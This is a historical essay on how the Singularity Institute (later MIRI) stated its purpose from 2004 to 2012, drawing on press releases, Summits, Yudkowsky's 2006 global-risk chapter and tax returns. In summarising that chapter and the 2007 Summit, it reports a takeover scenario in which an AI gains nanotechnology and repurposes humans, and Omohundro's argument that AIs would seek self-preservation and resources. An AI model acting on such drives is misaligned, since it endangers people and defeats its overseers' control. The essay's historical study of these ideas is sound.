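The bulletin's closing paragraph may be partly based on the older sentence. The institute wrote there of "solely pursuing a beneficial singularity", while the text that Nova quoted has "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". Both use the unusual word "solely". Perhaps somebody revised the old sentence by replacing "creating" with the softer "pursuing" and adding "beneficial", though the resemblance could be a coincidence. Captures of the website's front page and About page from March to June 2004 would be the best way to find out.

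### What the public heard about AI going wrong

In July 2004 the institute took its message to a much larger audience with a website called 3 Laws Unsafe. It timed the site to coincide with the film *I, Robot*, loosely based on Asimov's stories, which was due to open on 16 July. The blog post *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004) quoted the institute's plan for the campaign on 10 May, in almost the same words as the bulletin. This helps to confirm that part of the bulletin, even though the surviving copy has altered web addresses.

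The campaign's message was that Asimov's Three Laws would not make real machines safe. In *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, Emerson (2004) called the constraints in the film "extremely dangerous" as an approach to moral AI, and hoped the film's release would interest more people in "the perils and promise of strong AI research". Michael Anissimov, the advocacy director, added that computing power and brain science would very probably lead to AI eventually, and that the public needed to know much more about the issue.

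Yudkowsky had criticized Asimov's laws in earlier writing, but there he treated them as an obstacle that outsiders might put in the way of a competent project. In 2004 the institute used them to teach the general public that an AI could be dangerous even if its makers had tried to make it safe.

It did so mildly. The press release doesn't mention extinction and contains no proposal to delay building an AI. The word "Singularity" appears only in the institute's name. Emerson offered the institute's research, which was meant to create a mind "humane in nature", as the better alternative to the laws. The release counts as a yes on danger only if "perils" is read generously to mean a major threat, because Emerson applied the words "extremely dangerous" to a method of control and not to AI itself.

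The notice reached many people. Emerson (2004) got a version of it posted on the blog Boing Boing the day the film opened. The technology site Slashdot ran it above a reader's review in *I, Robot Hits the Theaters*, which drew 639 comments, though many of them were surely about the film.

Yudkowsky's own publication that season, "Collective Volition", was for people who already followed the subject. It updated the part of the theory that describes what a Friendly AI should try to do. The version now called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says its information was current as of May 2004. Yudkowsky (2004) joked there that the information shouldn't become badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, then added that the insight had taken two days.

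In this theory, the AI uses evidence about people to work out what they would really want, and acts on an approximation of the combined wishes of humankind rather than a list of values written by the programmers. On SL4 in June 2004, Yudkowsky explained that these wishes would govern the AI's own code, rather than being something outside the AI for it to satisfy, and could lead to the AI being replaced with something else altogether. He emphasised the condition on which all this depended: "If the FAI works correctly".

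The proposal answered part of Hibbard's critique. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) agreed that it no longer relied on undefined terms such as "valid" and "good", but thought that it still discounted politics. Yudkowsky had answered the political problem in 2003 by arguing that a sufficiently fair method would leave people "nothing to fight over". The proposal tried to supply such a method by giving weight to everyone's wishes.

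The Foresight Institute carried Yudkowsky's announcement in June. In *Update to Friendly AI theory*, Yudkowsky (2004) described an "ultrapowerful superintelligent recursively self-improving optimization process" and what it was supposed to do "if the Singularity Institute can get it running". He wrote that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume that the whole human species agreed and he could "go ahead and do it". He was joking about the consent, though he did plan to build the AI. A newcomer could learn from the notice that the AI would be immensely powerful and that its purpose was still under revision, but the notice didn't explain the danger.

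### A new view or a new director

Emerson joined the institute between the Hibbard exchange and the bulletin, so he might have changed the wording. He had helped John Smart organise the first Accelerating Change Conference, and in September 2003 he offered SL4 readers $50 off the registration fee (Emerson, 2003, *The World's First Singularity Conference*). The institute's new director had therefore done the kind of work that Brian Atkins left to Smart in 2000, and the bulletin lists marketing and fundraising among Emerson's skills.

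Much of the new vocabulary probably came from Emerson. "Humane", "responsible" and "safe" recur throughout the bulletin, and the July press release even describes the institute's original purpose in these terms. In it, Emerson says the founders set up the institute in 2000 for "the pursuit of ethically enhanced intelligence by creating humane AI". Yudkowsky's description in September 2000 had been "We're here to build the superintelligence." In June 2004 Yudkowsky still wrote as he always had, with the joke about going ahead unless the human species objected, so for a time the institute's public writing had two different styles.

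But Yudkowsky and Hibbard had both used the phrase "safe singularity" on 26 May 2003, more than nine months before Emerson's appointment. That month Yudkowsky also gave his opinion that Friendliness was very hard and that guidelines couldn't replace deep understanding. Programmers can reasonably work on safety as they go along if it is a small part of the project, but once it looks harder than the rest and they can't try again, it makes sense to finish the theory first. The condition in the bulletin follows naturally from what Yudkowsky had already told Hibbard.

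The condition's placement is further evidence against a mere change of voice. It appears in the bulletin's most technical item and concerns the order of the institute's research, which a director hired for management and fundraising is unlikely to have settled without Yudkowsky. It wasn't good publicity either. In a later essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalled that admitting "I'm not ready to write code" lowers an AI researcher's status with both colleagues and the public. The institute made almost the same admission in May 2004 to the programmers it was trying to recruit.

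The condition is therefore better evidence of a change of view than the softer descriptions of the institute, which are better evidence of a change of voice. It is harder to judge how long the policy had existed before May 2004. This was the institute's first bulletin, so there are no earlier issues to check for the policy, and Emerson may just have been the first person to give it a regular place to appear. On a strict reading, the bracket for Condition runs from 10 May 2003 to 18 May 2004. For a reader who doesn't accept the reply to Hibbard as a starting point, it begins in June 2001.

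The bracket for Mission can start no earlier than 15 July 2004, because the press release of that date still gave the institute's purpose as creating an AI. For Speed, the last firm evidence of haste is the FAQ extract of 18 May, if reprinting an old answer counts as endorsing it. The impression of haste lasted longer. In April 2006 a reader named Kip Werking, commenting on Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* (2006), asked why the institute would hasten the Singularity if it was more likely than not to be a disaster.

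## 2005 to 2008: the language of risk reaches a wider public

The institute's staff had apparently been speaking to outside audiences about extinction for some time when Kip Werking asked why the institute would hasten a probable disaster. For 2005, Timelines lists "AI and existential risk presentations" at Stanford, the Immortality Institute's Life Extension Conference and the Terasem Foundation. If the institute advertised the talks in those words, it was putting risk first. But Timelines cites the same source for events as late as 2009, so the description may date from years after the talks.

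### The Wikipedia article and the Thiel appeal

*Yudkowsky*, the surviving copy of the Wikipedia article of 1 November 2005, provides a check from closer to the time. It describes the institute's goal as developing a theory of Friendly AI and implementing it in software, because a Singularity was likely and its outcome would depend heavily on the structure of the first AI to exceed human intelligence. The institute also believed that a reliably altruistic AI offered a better prospect of dealing with disease, poverty and hunger than any other project.

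The article's account of the founding mentions the "great risk and opportunity" of smarter-than-human intelligence. Its account of the early years is more specific about the threat, describing donors who saw rogue AI as a greater danger than biological, nuclear or nanotechnological weapons. In January 2000 Yudkowsky had thought nanotechnology was the most likely cause of human extinction, so if the article is right, the institute's donors now ranked the two dangers the other way round.

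The article isn't a fully independent check, because a supporter or member of staff probably wrote much of it. The writer knew that the institute had "quietly shelved" the Flare language, why it had done so, and which languages it might use for the AI instead. The article is good evidence of how people close to the institute described its work, and they still described that work as building an AI.

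The institute ran its largest appeal so far, the Singularity Challenge, from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched donations up to $100,000. The appeal raised $200,000 in all, compared with $35,000 for the one from July to October 2004. According to *Singularity Institute*, the money was for more full-time staff, another research fellow and a conference at Stanford. The appeal's name suggests that the institute still expected the Singularity to attract donors, but the name alone doesn't show whether the appeal put the Singularity's promise or its risks first.

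Emerson told Fight Aging!, a blog about extending healthy life, that Thiel had become involved partly because he was impressed by the institute's "vision and objectives" and especially by Yudkowsky's work. That reason could fit a donor who feared AI or one who was eager for it.

### What Emerson told a critic

In April 2006, Werking argued with the institute's staff in the comments on the same blog. He first complained that they seemed far too confident of a good outcome. Michael Anissimov, the advocacy director, replied that everyone was "horribly afraid" of a disaster, and that they spent much of their time arguing that the Singularity was more likely to go wrong than right. Werking then asked why they wanted to hurry. He could see one possible answer, that a careful group might need to build the AI before a careless one did.

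Emerson replied instead that the institute meant to find out whether Friendly AI was a viable way of ensuring an acceptable "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, and to create a Friendly AI if the research showed that it was.

Werking answered by quoting *Why Work Toward the Singularity*, the introductory page of October 2002, which was still on the website. Werking found nothing conditional in the three aims it gave for the institute. The first was to bring the Singularity about sooner, so that people would benefit sooner. The second was to end a "window of vulnerability", which would last as long as humanity could improve its technology but not its intelligence. The third was to ensure that whoever brought the Singularity about understood the implications.

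Emerson accepted that the quotations had given a wrong impression. He said some of the site was four or five years out of date and he hoped to update it after the conference, if that was the best use of the staff's time. The sentence about accelerating the Singularity was still on the site in 2011, when a prospective supporter complained about it. For years, then, people could read about benefits and haste on the website, even though the director talked about danger and conditions when questioned.

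Emerson's replies meet the Speed criterion. The best earlier comparison is Yudkowsky's September 2000 reply to Natasha Vita-More, who had also asked what the institute was for. Yudkowsky told her that "time is valuable". When Emerson was challenged about haste, he did not defend it, and he disowned the text that recommended it. The charge of recklessness gave him a reason to stress caution, but he could have answered it by arguing that speed was safer, as Yudkowsky had in 2001.

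Whether the institute's mission had turned to risk is harder to judge. Emerson wrote that people should decide how to spend their time by asking how best to minimise "net existential risk", and he leaned slightly towards thinking that an intelligence explosion would not turn out well. But he still described the institute's intent as ultimately to create a Friendly AI, so its mission had not turned to risk.

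### The first Singularity Summit

Five days later the institute described itself more cheerfully in a press release that Yudkowsky forwarded to SL4. Its main goal was "to ensure the creation of beneficial AI", and it hoped to build a community of gifted researchers who would "accelerate" three fields. One of these was the Singularity, by which the institute probably meant research on the subject, though read strictly the phrase could be a call to hasten the event itself. The last field listed was catastrophic risks, which the release connected with "anticipated technologies" in general, not with AI in particular.

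The release was for the Singularity Summit at Stanford on 13 May 2006, a free event with an audience of about 1,300. Its publicity was deliberately balanced. Todd Davies of Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program said that some people worked to hasten the Singularity while others thought it unlikely, or even dangerous. Yudkowsky was to ask how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. Bostrom was to ask whether superintelligence would help to reduce other existential risks, such as war with nanotechnology, so the advertisement presented AI as a possible remedy. According to IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), Bostrom announced his title on the day as "Existential Risks and Artificial Intelligence" and said he would speak mainly about the risks.

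The Summit is weak evidence of the institute's own views, because the institute shared the event with others. Emerson himself corrected Fight Aging! for calling the institute the principal force behind the Summit, explaining that Stanford's programme had organised it. Joshua Fox, a supporter who first came across the institute in 2005, discussed the Summits in *The Singularity Wars*, written after the institute changed its name in 2013. He described them as its main means of publicity but "always off-topic", since speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them.

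### Yudkowsky's case for the danger of AI

Yudkowsky (2006) made the institute's fullest public case about the danger in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He wrote it in 2005 and 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković.

On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky released a draft chapter titled "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk". He called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it (Yudkowsky, 2006, *Two draft papers*). Newcomers to Friendly AI would now start with a chapter on global catastrophe. By the draft of 31 August, he had added the words "Positive and Negative Factor" to the title, so that it covered AI's promise as well as its risk, with the promise first.

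Yudkowsky began by arguing that few people would deliberately destroy the world, so he worried more about someone doing it by pressing a button they thought did something else. He thought AI was especially likely to produce such mistakes, because people easily believe they understand it when they don't.

He traced this false confidence to human evolution. Suppose a biological trait needs ten genes, and each is carried independently by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten and so have the working trait. Complex traits can therefore evolve only from genes that nearly everyone already has, so all humans share the same basic mental equipment. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works well between humans, but an AI need not share any of that equipment. Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs could differ more from each other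 than a person does from a petunia.

Knowing this doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the mistake. He cited an experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places at once but retold stories as though God were in only one. Other subjects made the same mistake, somewhat less often, about Uncomp, an imaginary computer with sensors covering the whole Earth.

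Yudkowsky argued that the difficulty of predicting what an AI will do does not make designing a safe one hopeless. Engineers can say that a bridge will carry thirty tons without predicting how an arbitrary structure will behave, because they choose a design they understand and add a safety margin. The disaster he feared would come from researchers who combined working algorithms without understanding the whole, and who only vaguely expected the result to be friendly. He considered researchers who knew that they didn't know how to make an AI friendly much less of a threat.

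He also thought people underestimated what intelligence can do, because the word makes them think of Einstein rather than the difference between humans and mice. In his scenario, an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person works out how to make proteins fold into tiny machines, orders the ingredients from laboratories, and has molecular nanotechnology within about a week, which for the AI amounts to some nineteen thousand years of thought. It could then rearrange the solar system to suit its goals. It wouldn't have to hate people to harm them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In 2001 he had attributed a similar story to an imagined sceptic and answered it, but in 2006 he presented it as his own warning, though he admitted that he had invented the details.

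Yudkowsky gave no probability of disaster in the chapter. He wrote that there were no statistics from which to calculate one, whereas there are for asteroid strikes, and that this made the problem more worrying. But a lack of data can't by itself show that a risk is large. His case depends mainly on whether an AI's intelligence could jump suddenly. He thought such jumps were likely, but said he couldn't prove it with a precise calculation.

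### What he asked readers to do about speed

Yudkowsky sorted ways of reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. One determined group can carry out a local strategy. A majoritarian strategy needs most people to comply, as an effective law does, and a unanimous strategy fails if a single person refuses.

If intelligence can jump suddenly, the first AI to pass some threshold may decide everyone's future, much as humans came to dominate their close relatives the chimpanzees. Making most AIs friendly would then not suffice, since one unfriendly AI could pass the threshold first. A single local effort could succeed, though the technical work would be very hard. If there are no sudden jumps and no single AI can cause a global catastrophe, ordinary politics may work. For that case Yudkowsky suggested a law requiring researchers to report publicly how they meant to make their AIs friendly.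 In 2003 he had challenged Bill Hibbard, whom he thanked for comments on the chapter, to name one enforceable regulation that would help.

He applied the same classification to the speed of research. One group can speed up a technology it likes, but slowing down a dangerous one takes a majority, and stopping one usually takes everybody. He therefore asked readers to consider which technologies they could realistically speed up or slow down, and in what order they would like them to arrive, instead of asking whether to develop a technology.

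As in 2001, he wanted Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology and thought faster computers reduced safety on balance. He joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. He thought enhancing human intelligence would help but expected it to take too long. He told people who wanted enhancement to come before AI to work on speeding it up, and added that "it would be difficult to convince me to slow down".

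The advice is therefore to speed up safety research but not AI in general. In 2001 he had told people to choose the technology they liked and "try to accelerate it", and had wanted a Friendly AI soon after computers were powerful enough to run one. The chapter omits that timetable but still describes a race in which somebody had to succeed "before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard". The answer on Speed is therefore yes only on a generous reading.

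It is also doubtful that Yudkowsky made work on friendliness a condition for starting to write an AI. He argued that nobody could add friendliness to a finished design at the last moment, and that someone would have to work on it for "years and years" beforehand, but he didn't forbid programmers to start in the meantime.

Yudkowsky made one remark that bears on Mission. If some way of enhancing humans proved easier and safer than AI, and powerful enough to affect existential risk, he wrote, "I may switch jobs." By then he saw building an AI as a means of reducing risk, and he was prepared to give it up for a better one. He was speaking for himself, though, and an institute for artificial intelligence could not have switched so easily.

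### The appeal, video and blog of 2007

The institute's public notices in 2007 were short, and most of them put promise first. In May it announced a new appeal with a target of $400,000, with Thiel again matching donations. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* quotes the opening, in which the institute said it expected humanity to create a powerful AI in the coming decades and existed to confront this urgent challenge, "the opportunity and the risk". The institute was telling donors that risk was part of its reason for existing, but it put opportunity first. It called the challenge urgent but didn't ask anyone to build an AI sooner.

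Emerson sent a different summary to the popular blog Boing Boing. According to Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007), dated 10 May, the money was for a long-term research programme to develop "safe, stable self-improving systems". The new purpose on the institute's tax return for 2007 uses much the same words. This wording clearly meets the Safe design criterion but clearly does not meet Mission, because the research was supposed to produce an AI.

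The same notice advertised a ten-minute introductory video featuring interviews with Barney Pell, Aubrey de Grey, Christine Peterson and others. De Grey was known for his work on ageing and Peterson for hers on nanotechnology, so the institute was introducing itself partly through respected people from neighbouring fields. Timelines dates the video's appearance on YouTube to 16 May. The notice doesn't indicate how the speakers divided their time between hopes and dangers.

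The institute's blog followed within weeks. KurzweilAI's *Singularity Institute Blog Launched* (2007), dated 28 May, describes the institute as working to make it more likely that "the promise of AI is realized for the benefit of everyone". This description implies that the benefit might not happen, but mentions no other risk. The wording may have come from the editors of KurzweilAI, which belonged to Ray Kurzweil, the best-known optimist about the Singularity, who had recently joined the institute's board. The oldest surviving post on the institute's blog is Yudkowsky's "The Power of Intelligence", from 10 July.

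### The Summits of 2007 and 2008

The second Summit, titled "AI and the Future of Humanity", took place in San Francisco on 8 and 9 September 2007. Modha (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, quoted the institute's advertisement, which called the present "a window of opportunity to shape how we develop advanced artificial intelligence". The old web page had described a window of vulnerability. The new phrase again only implies the danger that AI could develop badly if nobody shaped it.

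Newspaper readers learned even less about unfriendly AI from the organisers. *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence* (Abate, 2007), a San Francisco Chronicle story, quoted Thiel's warning that people can use inventions for good or evil, and that an "Orwellian state" might use AI. His warning was about the people who control an AI, not about an AI with the wrong goals. Emerson talked about search engines, video games and a car that had driven itself across the Mojave Desert. Abate, rather than the organisers, brought up killer machines, from the film *I, Robot*.

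People who attended heard much more. Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, written for Reason magazine, that the institute's chief goal was to make sure any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. One speaker, Peter Voss, the founder of an AI company, thought AIs would almost certainly arrive within ten years and looked forward to their ending poverty. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would try to preserve itself and acquire resources whatever its goals, which could make it a dangerous competitor. Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine the values that the ancient Greeks would have given an AI. Such an AI would presumably have kept slavery.

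Bailey doubted that governments could stop everyone from building AIs in secret, and concluded that people should support the institute's efforts "to create friendly AI first". So an attentive outsider came away in September 2007 aware of both the danger of unfriendly AI and the race to build a friendly one first. Timelines and *Singularity Institute* give only the date and place of the third Summit, held in San Jose on 25 October 2008, so there is no self-description to score.

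### Ben Goertzel and OpenCog

The institute's spending is the best evidence that its turn to caution was not settled. In 2007 Ben Goertzel became the institute's director of research. He was developing general AI at the company Novamente, and at that year's Summit he described self-improving AIs that would live as babies or pets in the online world Second Life, where users could teach them.

In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote a series of posts about his past mistakes about AI. That same year, the institute gave a grant to help found OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. According to Timelines, Novamente donated a large body of code and designs from 2001 to 2007. Google's Summer of Code paid for eleven interns to work on the project that summer.

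This is hard to reconcile with the requirement in the May 2004 bulletin that a good outcome be proved before any dangerous project began. There is no sign of such a proof for OpenCog. Because the project was open source, careless developers could use its code as freely as careful ones. In his chapter, Yudkowsky had described a nightmare in which powerful AI techniques were publicly available but useless for building a friendly AI. A successful OpenCog might have added to the supply of such techniques.

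The leaders may have thought that OpenCog was too far from human-level intelligence to be dangerous, in which case the 2004 policy didn't apply to it. Or they may have disagreed with one another. Timelines somewhat supports the second explanation. Despite his title, Goertzel worked only on OpenCog at the institute, and he stepped down in 2010, after Emerson had left and the institute had given the project less attention. His essay that year against the "Scary Idea" shows how much he disagreed with colleagues who wanted proof of safety first.

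Neither explanation changes when the condition first appeared in the institute's writing. But the bulletin alone would have misled a donor about what the institute was willing to fund four years later.

### The signs at the end of 2008

The table adds a column for whichever came first, promise or risk. The other marks are the same as before.

| Text | First | Safe design | Danger | Condition | Speed | Mission |
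|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article, November 2005 | Promise | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | – | No |
| Emerson's replies to Werking, April 2006 | Risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Press release for the first Summit, April 2006 | Promise | Yes | Doubtful | – | Doubtful | No |
| Yudkowsky's chapter, August 2006 | Promise in the title, risk in the text | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | – |
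| Appeal for $400,000, May 2007 | Promise | Yes | Doubtful | – | – | No |
| Notice of the blog, May 2007 | Promise | Doubtful | – | – | – | No |

The bracket for Speed runs from 18 May 2004, when the institute reprinted its advice to accelerate AI, to 8 April 2006, when Emerson disowned similar advice in comments on a blog. If blog comments don't count as a statement of policy, the bracket could end on 31 August 2006 with Yudkowsky's chapter, but only on a generous reading of it. On the strictest reading, Speed was still missing at the end of 2008, because Yudkowsky still wanted to win a race.

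The institute did not meet the Mission criterion in this period on any reading. It spoke of risk more often than it had in 2002, but whenever it stated its purpose, that purpose was still to develop an AI or to ensure that AI's potential benefits were realized. The first statement that clearly meets the criterion dates from 2010, when Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that the institute "aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe" from an intelligence explosion. Based on the institute's public notices, the date range for the change in Mission can start no earlier than May 2007.

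## What the tax returns say, and how late they say it

The institute also stated its purpose each year in its tax return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. It changed the statement only twice between its returns for 2000 and 2012. It wrote each statement after the year had ended, and seems mostly to have copied it from the previous return, so the returns may show changes in its mission late.

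### Who files Form 990, and when

In 2000 a charity had to file a return if it normally took in more than $25,000 a year, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 and Form 990-EZ* (2000). A charity in its first year could skip the return if donors had given or pledged no more than $37,500. One with receipts below $100,000 and assets below $250,000 could use the shorter Form 990-EZ, as the institute did for 2000. For an accounting year ending in December, the return was due on 15 May. A charity could get three more months automatically and another three if it gave a good reason, so it could file a return for 2000 on time as late as 15 November 2001.

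The form has a line for the organisation's "primary exempt purpose", the aim that justifies its tax exemption. *Exhibit 10 to Palmer Decl* (2011), a court exhibit posted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, reproduces another organisation's return for 2004, which gives the purpose in a few words on that line and then describes the year's achievements.

Anyone could request a copy of a return from the IRS or from the charity, which had to keep each one available for three years. The IRS warned charities that some people would learn about them only from this form, so it asked them to describe their programmes fully. It also estimated that the short form took about 51 hours, more than half of it on record-keeping. A small charity had little reason to add to that work by rewriting a sentence that had caused no trouble the year before.

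MIRI's web page *Transparency and Financials* links to its tax returns for every year from 2000 to 2022. The news organisation ProPublica keeps a second set, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which starts with the return for 2001. The three statements of purpose below are quoted from Timelines, not from the returns.

### The three statements of purpose

The tax returns for 2000 to 2006 gave the institute's purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The capital F shows that "Friendly" is the institute's own term, so the statement counts as a yes for Safe design. It counts as a no for Mission because the rest is only a promise to build an AI.

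In the returns for 2007 to 2009, the institute's stated purpose was to "develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", meaning an AI that can handle any kind of problem. The institute also meant to support new research and foster a research community. It had changed most of the wording but kept the aim, so Mission is still a no. Danger is doubtful because of the word "safe", as it was for the phrase "safe singularity" in the 2004 bulletin.

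The second statement was less cautious than the first in one respect. It described a community that would work on general AI and on "Safe and Friendly" AI, as if these were separate subjects, so a researcher with no interest in safety could have belonged to it. This suited the institute, which was helping to found OpenCog when the 2007 return was due.

Human survival first appears in the statement for 2010 to 2012. The institute now meant to develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, have its research community work on "safe" general AI, and "otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". The word "otherwise" makes the work on safe AI one of several ways to help humanity survive. The statement therefore gets a yes on Mission under the same rule as the 2011 strategic plan, though a strict reader could object that the "particulars"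 of an AI might amount to a working design. Danger remains doubtful, because the institute didn't name AI as a threat and the "advances" might include nanotechnology.

| Returns | Stated aim | Safe design | Danger | Condition | Speed | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly AI | Yes | – | – | – | No |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe general AI and a research community | Yes | Doubtful | – | – | No |
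| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe AI and help humanity survive | Yes | Doubtful | – | – | Yes |

The Condition and Speed columns are blank because nobody would expect a charity to state on this line when it would start building or how fast.

The second statement helps to date the change in Mission. The 2007 return used new wording and could not have been completed before January 2008, so the institute was still willing at that point to tell the government that its purpose was to develop an AI. The bracket for Mission can therefore start no earlier than 1 January 2008, about seven months later than the public notices alone allow. The returns for 2008 and 2009 contain the same sentence, but repeated wording is weak evidence for moving the start again.

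Much the same words had already appeared in the Boing Boing fundraising notice of 10 May 2007. The return for 2006, which still had the old sentence, was due five days after the notice. If the institute filed on time, it described its work differently to donors and to the government in the same month.

### How long a sentence can outlast a policy

The institute's later returns give a better idea of the delay. The returns for 2011 and 2012, both prepared after the strategic plan of August 2011, kept the statement from 2010. A sentence close to the plan's formal mission first appears in the return for 2013, which the institute could not have completed before 2014, at least two years and four months after the plan.

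That sentence has lasted even longer. According to Timelines, the 2013 return goes on to list the institute's activities, including advising "researchers, leasers and laypeople" (presumably a slip for "leaders"). The last item is to build a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals "as necessary". Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research*, a profile on a website about American nonprofits, contains the whole sentence with the same slip.

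The profile appears to draw on the return for 2024. Its ratio of liabilities to assets, 0.08, matches ProPublica's figures for that year, $1.25 million in liabilities and $16.5 million in assets, and for no other year since 2010. The statement in MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), the 2024 return itself, begins with the same words as in 2013, "To ensure that the creation of". So the sentence, including the slip, has probably stayed the same for eleven years.

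In May 2024 MIRI announced that it would concentrate on persuading the major powers to halt the development of the most advanced AI. That year's return still included the old sentence saying that MIRI might build a superhuman AI itself. The sentence doesn't contradict the campaign, since the words "as necessary" didn't commit MIRI to building one, but it doesn't indicate that MIRI was seeking a halt.

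New leaders seem to have kept their predecessors' sentence at first. The returns for 2004, 2005 and 2006, all prepared under Emerson, kept the founders' wording. Michael Vassar introduced himself as president in February 2009, but the return for 2009 still had the sentence from Emerson's time. Luke Muehlhauser took over as executive director in November 2011 and kept Vassar's sentence for two returns.

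The first return with a new statement is therefore good evidence of how somebody wanted to describe the institute when preparing it. A later return that repeats the statement is much weaker evidence. The word "Friendly" in the return for 2005, for example, shows only that nobody had objected to it strongly enough to change it.

The delay is also a reason not to read the 2010 statement as a change of mind in 2010. GiveWell was already describing the institute's mission as lowering the risks of AI by 29 June of that year. The return for 2009, which still gave the purpose as developing general AI, had been due about six weeks earlier. The institute probably began presenting itself as a group that reduced risk before it changed the wording on the form.

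### "Friendly" in the return for 2000

The first statement may not show that the founders wanted a Friendly AI from the start, because it comes from a return written after the founding. The return states that the institute "was incorporated in July 2000" and has no financial history for earlier years. Timelines, however, attaches the statement to the founding date, 27 July 2000.

Every later return in ProPublica's collection covers a year ending in December. If the first did too, nobody could have completed it before 1 January 2001, more than three months after Yudkowsky began using the term "Friendly AI" in public. The normal deadline of 15 May fell between the draft of *Creating Friendly AI* and its first full version, when Friendliness was taking up much of his time. The word in the return may reflect what the institute was working on in the spring of 2001 rather than what the founders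 had in mind the previous July.

The word wasn't yet a fixed part of how the institute described itself, either. The April 2001 notice on the Foresight Institute's website left it out of the long-term purpose. The notice and the return may be only a few weeks apart, so the difference between them doesn't show that the institute's aim had changed.

The signed return is one of three records that could narrow the date. The form has a space for the day an officer signed it, which Timelines doesn't give. The sentence must have existed by that day. A return signed before 18 April 2001 would replace the draft of *Creating Friendly AI* as the earliest text the institute itself issued that clearly meets Safe design, but one signed in the autumn of 2001 would add nothing.

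Even without a legible date, the "application pending" box at the top of the form could help show when the institute filed. The IRS told organisations to tick it if they were still waiting for a decision on their exemption, and Yudkowsky announced on 8 April 2001 that the institute's exemption had come through. A ticked box would therefore suggest that the institute filed in roughly the first three months of 2001.

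The application for exemption would be more informative, because the institute must have submitted it between its incorporation and that announcement. Applicants have to explain their purposes and planned activities to the IRS in some detail, so the application might describe the founding aim more fully than the posts of September 2000 do. The sentence on the return may also have been copied from it. If the application contains the phrase "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", the wording is older than the return, possibly by several months. If it describes an AI without mentioning benevolence, the institute added "Friendly" later.

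The application should also be easier to get than most records of its age. Under the rules in 2000, a charity could stop making a return public after three years, but the IRS set no such limit for applications. The public file includes the supporting documents and any letters from the IRS about the application.

The articles of incorporation, which legally created the institute, are the record closest in date to its founding. The institute was a nonprofit corporation under Georgia law, so the state should have a copy. If the articles mention Friendly AI, the term is at least six weeks older than its first known public use, and Safe design was part of the institute's aim from its first day. If they mention only the creation of an AI, they would be the second formal statement, after *The Plan to Singularity*, without the sign of Safe design. The date range for Safe design could then start on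 27 July 2000 instead of 1 January.

The articles of incorporation may well establish only the institute's founding date. Lawyers often write a charity's articles in the language of the tax code, with purposes such as "charitable, scientific and educational", so that the IRS will approve the exemption. Such wording would fit any of the institute's later missions. A charity can also amend its articles, so only the version filed in July 2000 would count. MIRI's page of financial documents includes neither the articles nor the exemption application.

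### What the institute spent its money on

The returns also contain accounts, which show whether the institute's spending matched its stated purpose. In 2011 Brandon Reinhart, who had never given to the institute and had no connection with it, went through its returns for 2002 to 2009 to decide whether to donate. He published the results on the forum LessWrong as *SIAI* (Reinhart, 2011).

The institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants in 2002, 2003 and 2004. The returns described the work as "of unique relevance and value" to the Singularity, to AI or to Friendly AI, so a theory of intelligence would have qualified as easily as a theory of benevolence, although the stated purpose in those years was a Friendly AI. The description also does not mention the safety condition that the institute had announced before the 2004 return was prepared, but this wording too may have been carried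 over from 2002.

According to Reinhart, the returns also state that no public funds went into the grants, because Yudkowsky was an officer of the institute. This is hard to reconcile with the May 2004 appeal for his salary, unless "public funds" meant government money. From 2006 the returns list his pay as an ordinary salary.

In 2007, the year of the new statement about developing general AI, the institute reported spending $101,577 on the Singularity Summit. Three donors gave the institute a total of $323,000 that year, including $125,000 from Peter Thiel. The Summit spending fits the second half of the new statement, about fostering a research community, better than the first, because a conference could help foster such a community but did little directly to build an AI.

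Reinhart also found mistakes in the accounts. The opening balance for 2006 was $70,179 lower than the previous year's figures implied, apparently because someone had left most of a year's programme costs out of one part of the 2005 return. Whoever prepared the returns missed an error of that size, so they may not have thought hard about a sentence that was already on the form.

Reinhart introduced the institute as an organisation working to reduce existential risk, "in particular" from AI. His newest return was for 2009, when the institute's stated purpose was still to develop general AI. He was waiting for the 2010 return, the first to mention humanity's survival, and on 13 December 2011 he was still preparing an update with its figures.

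## Testing the dates that later accounts give

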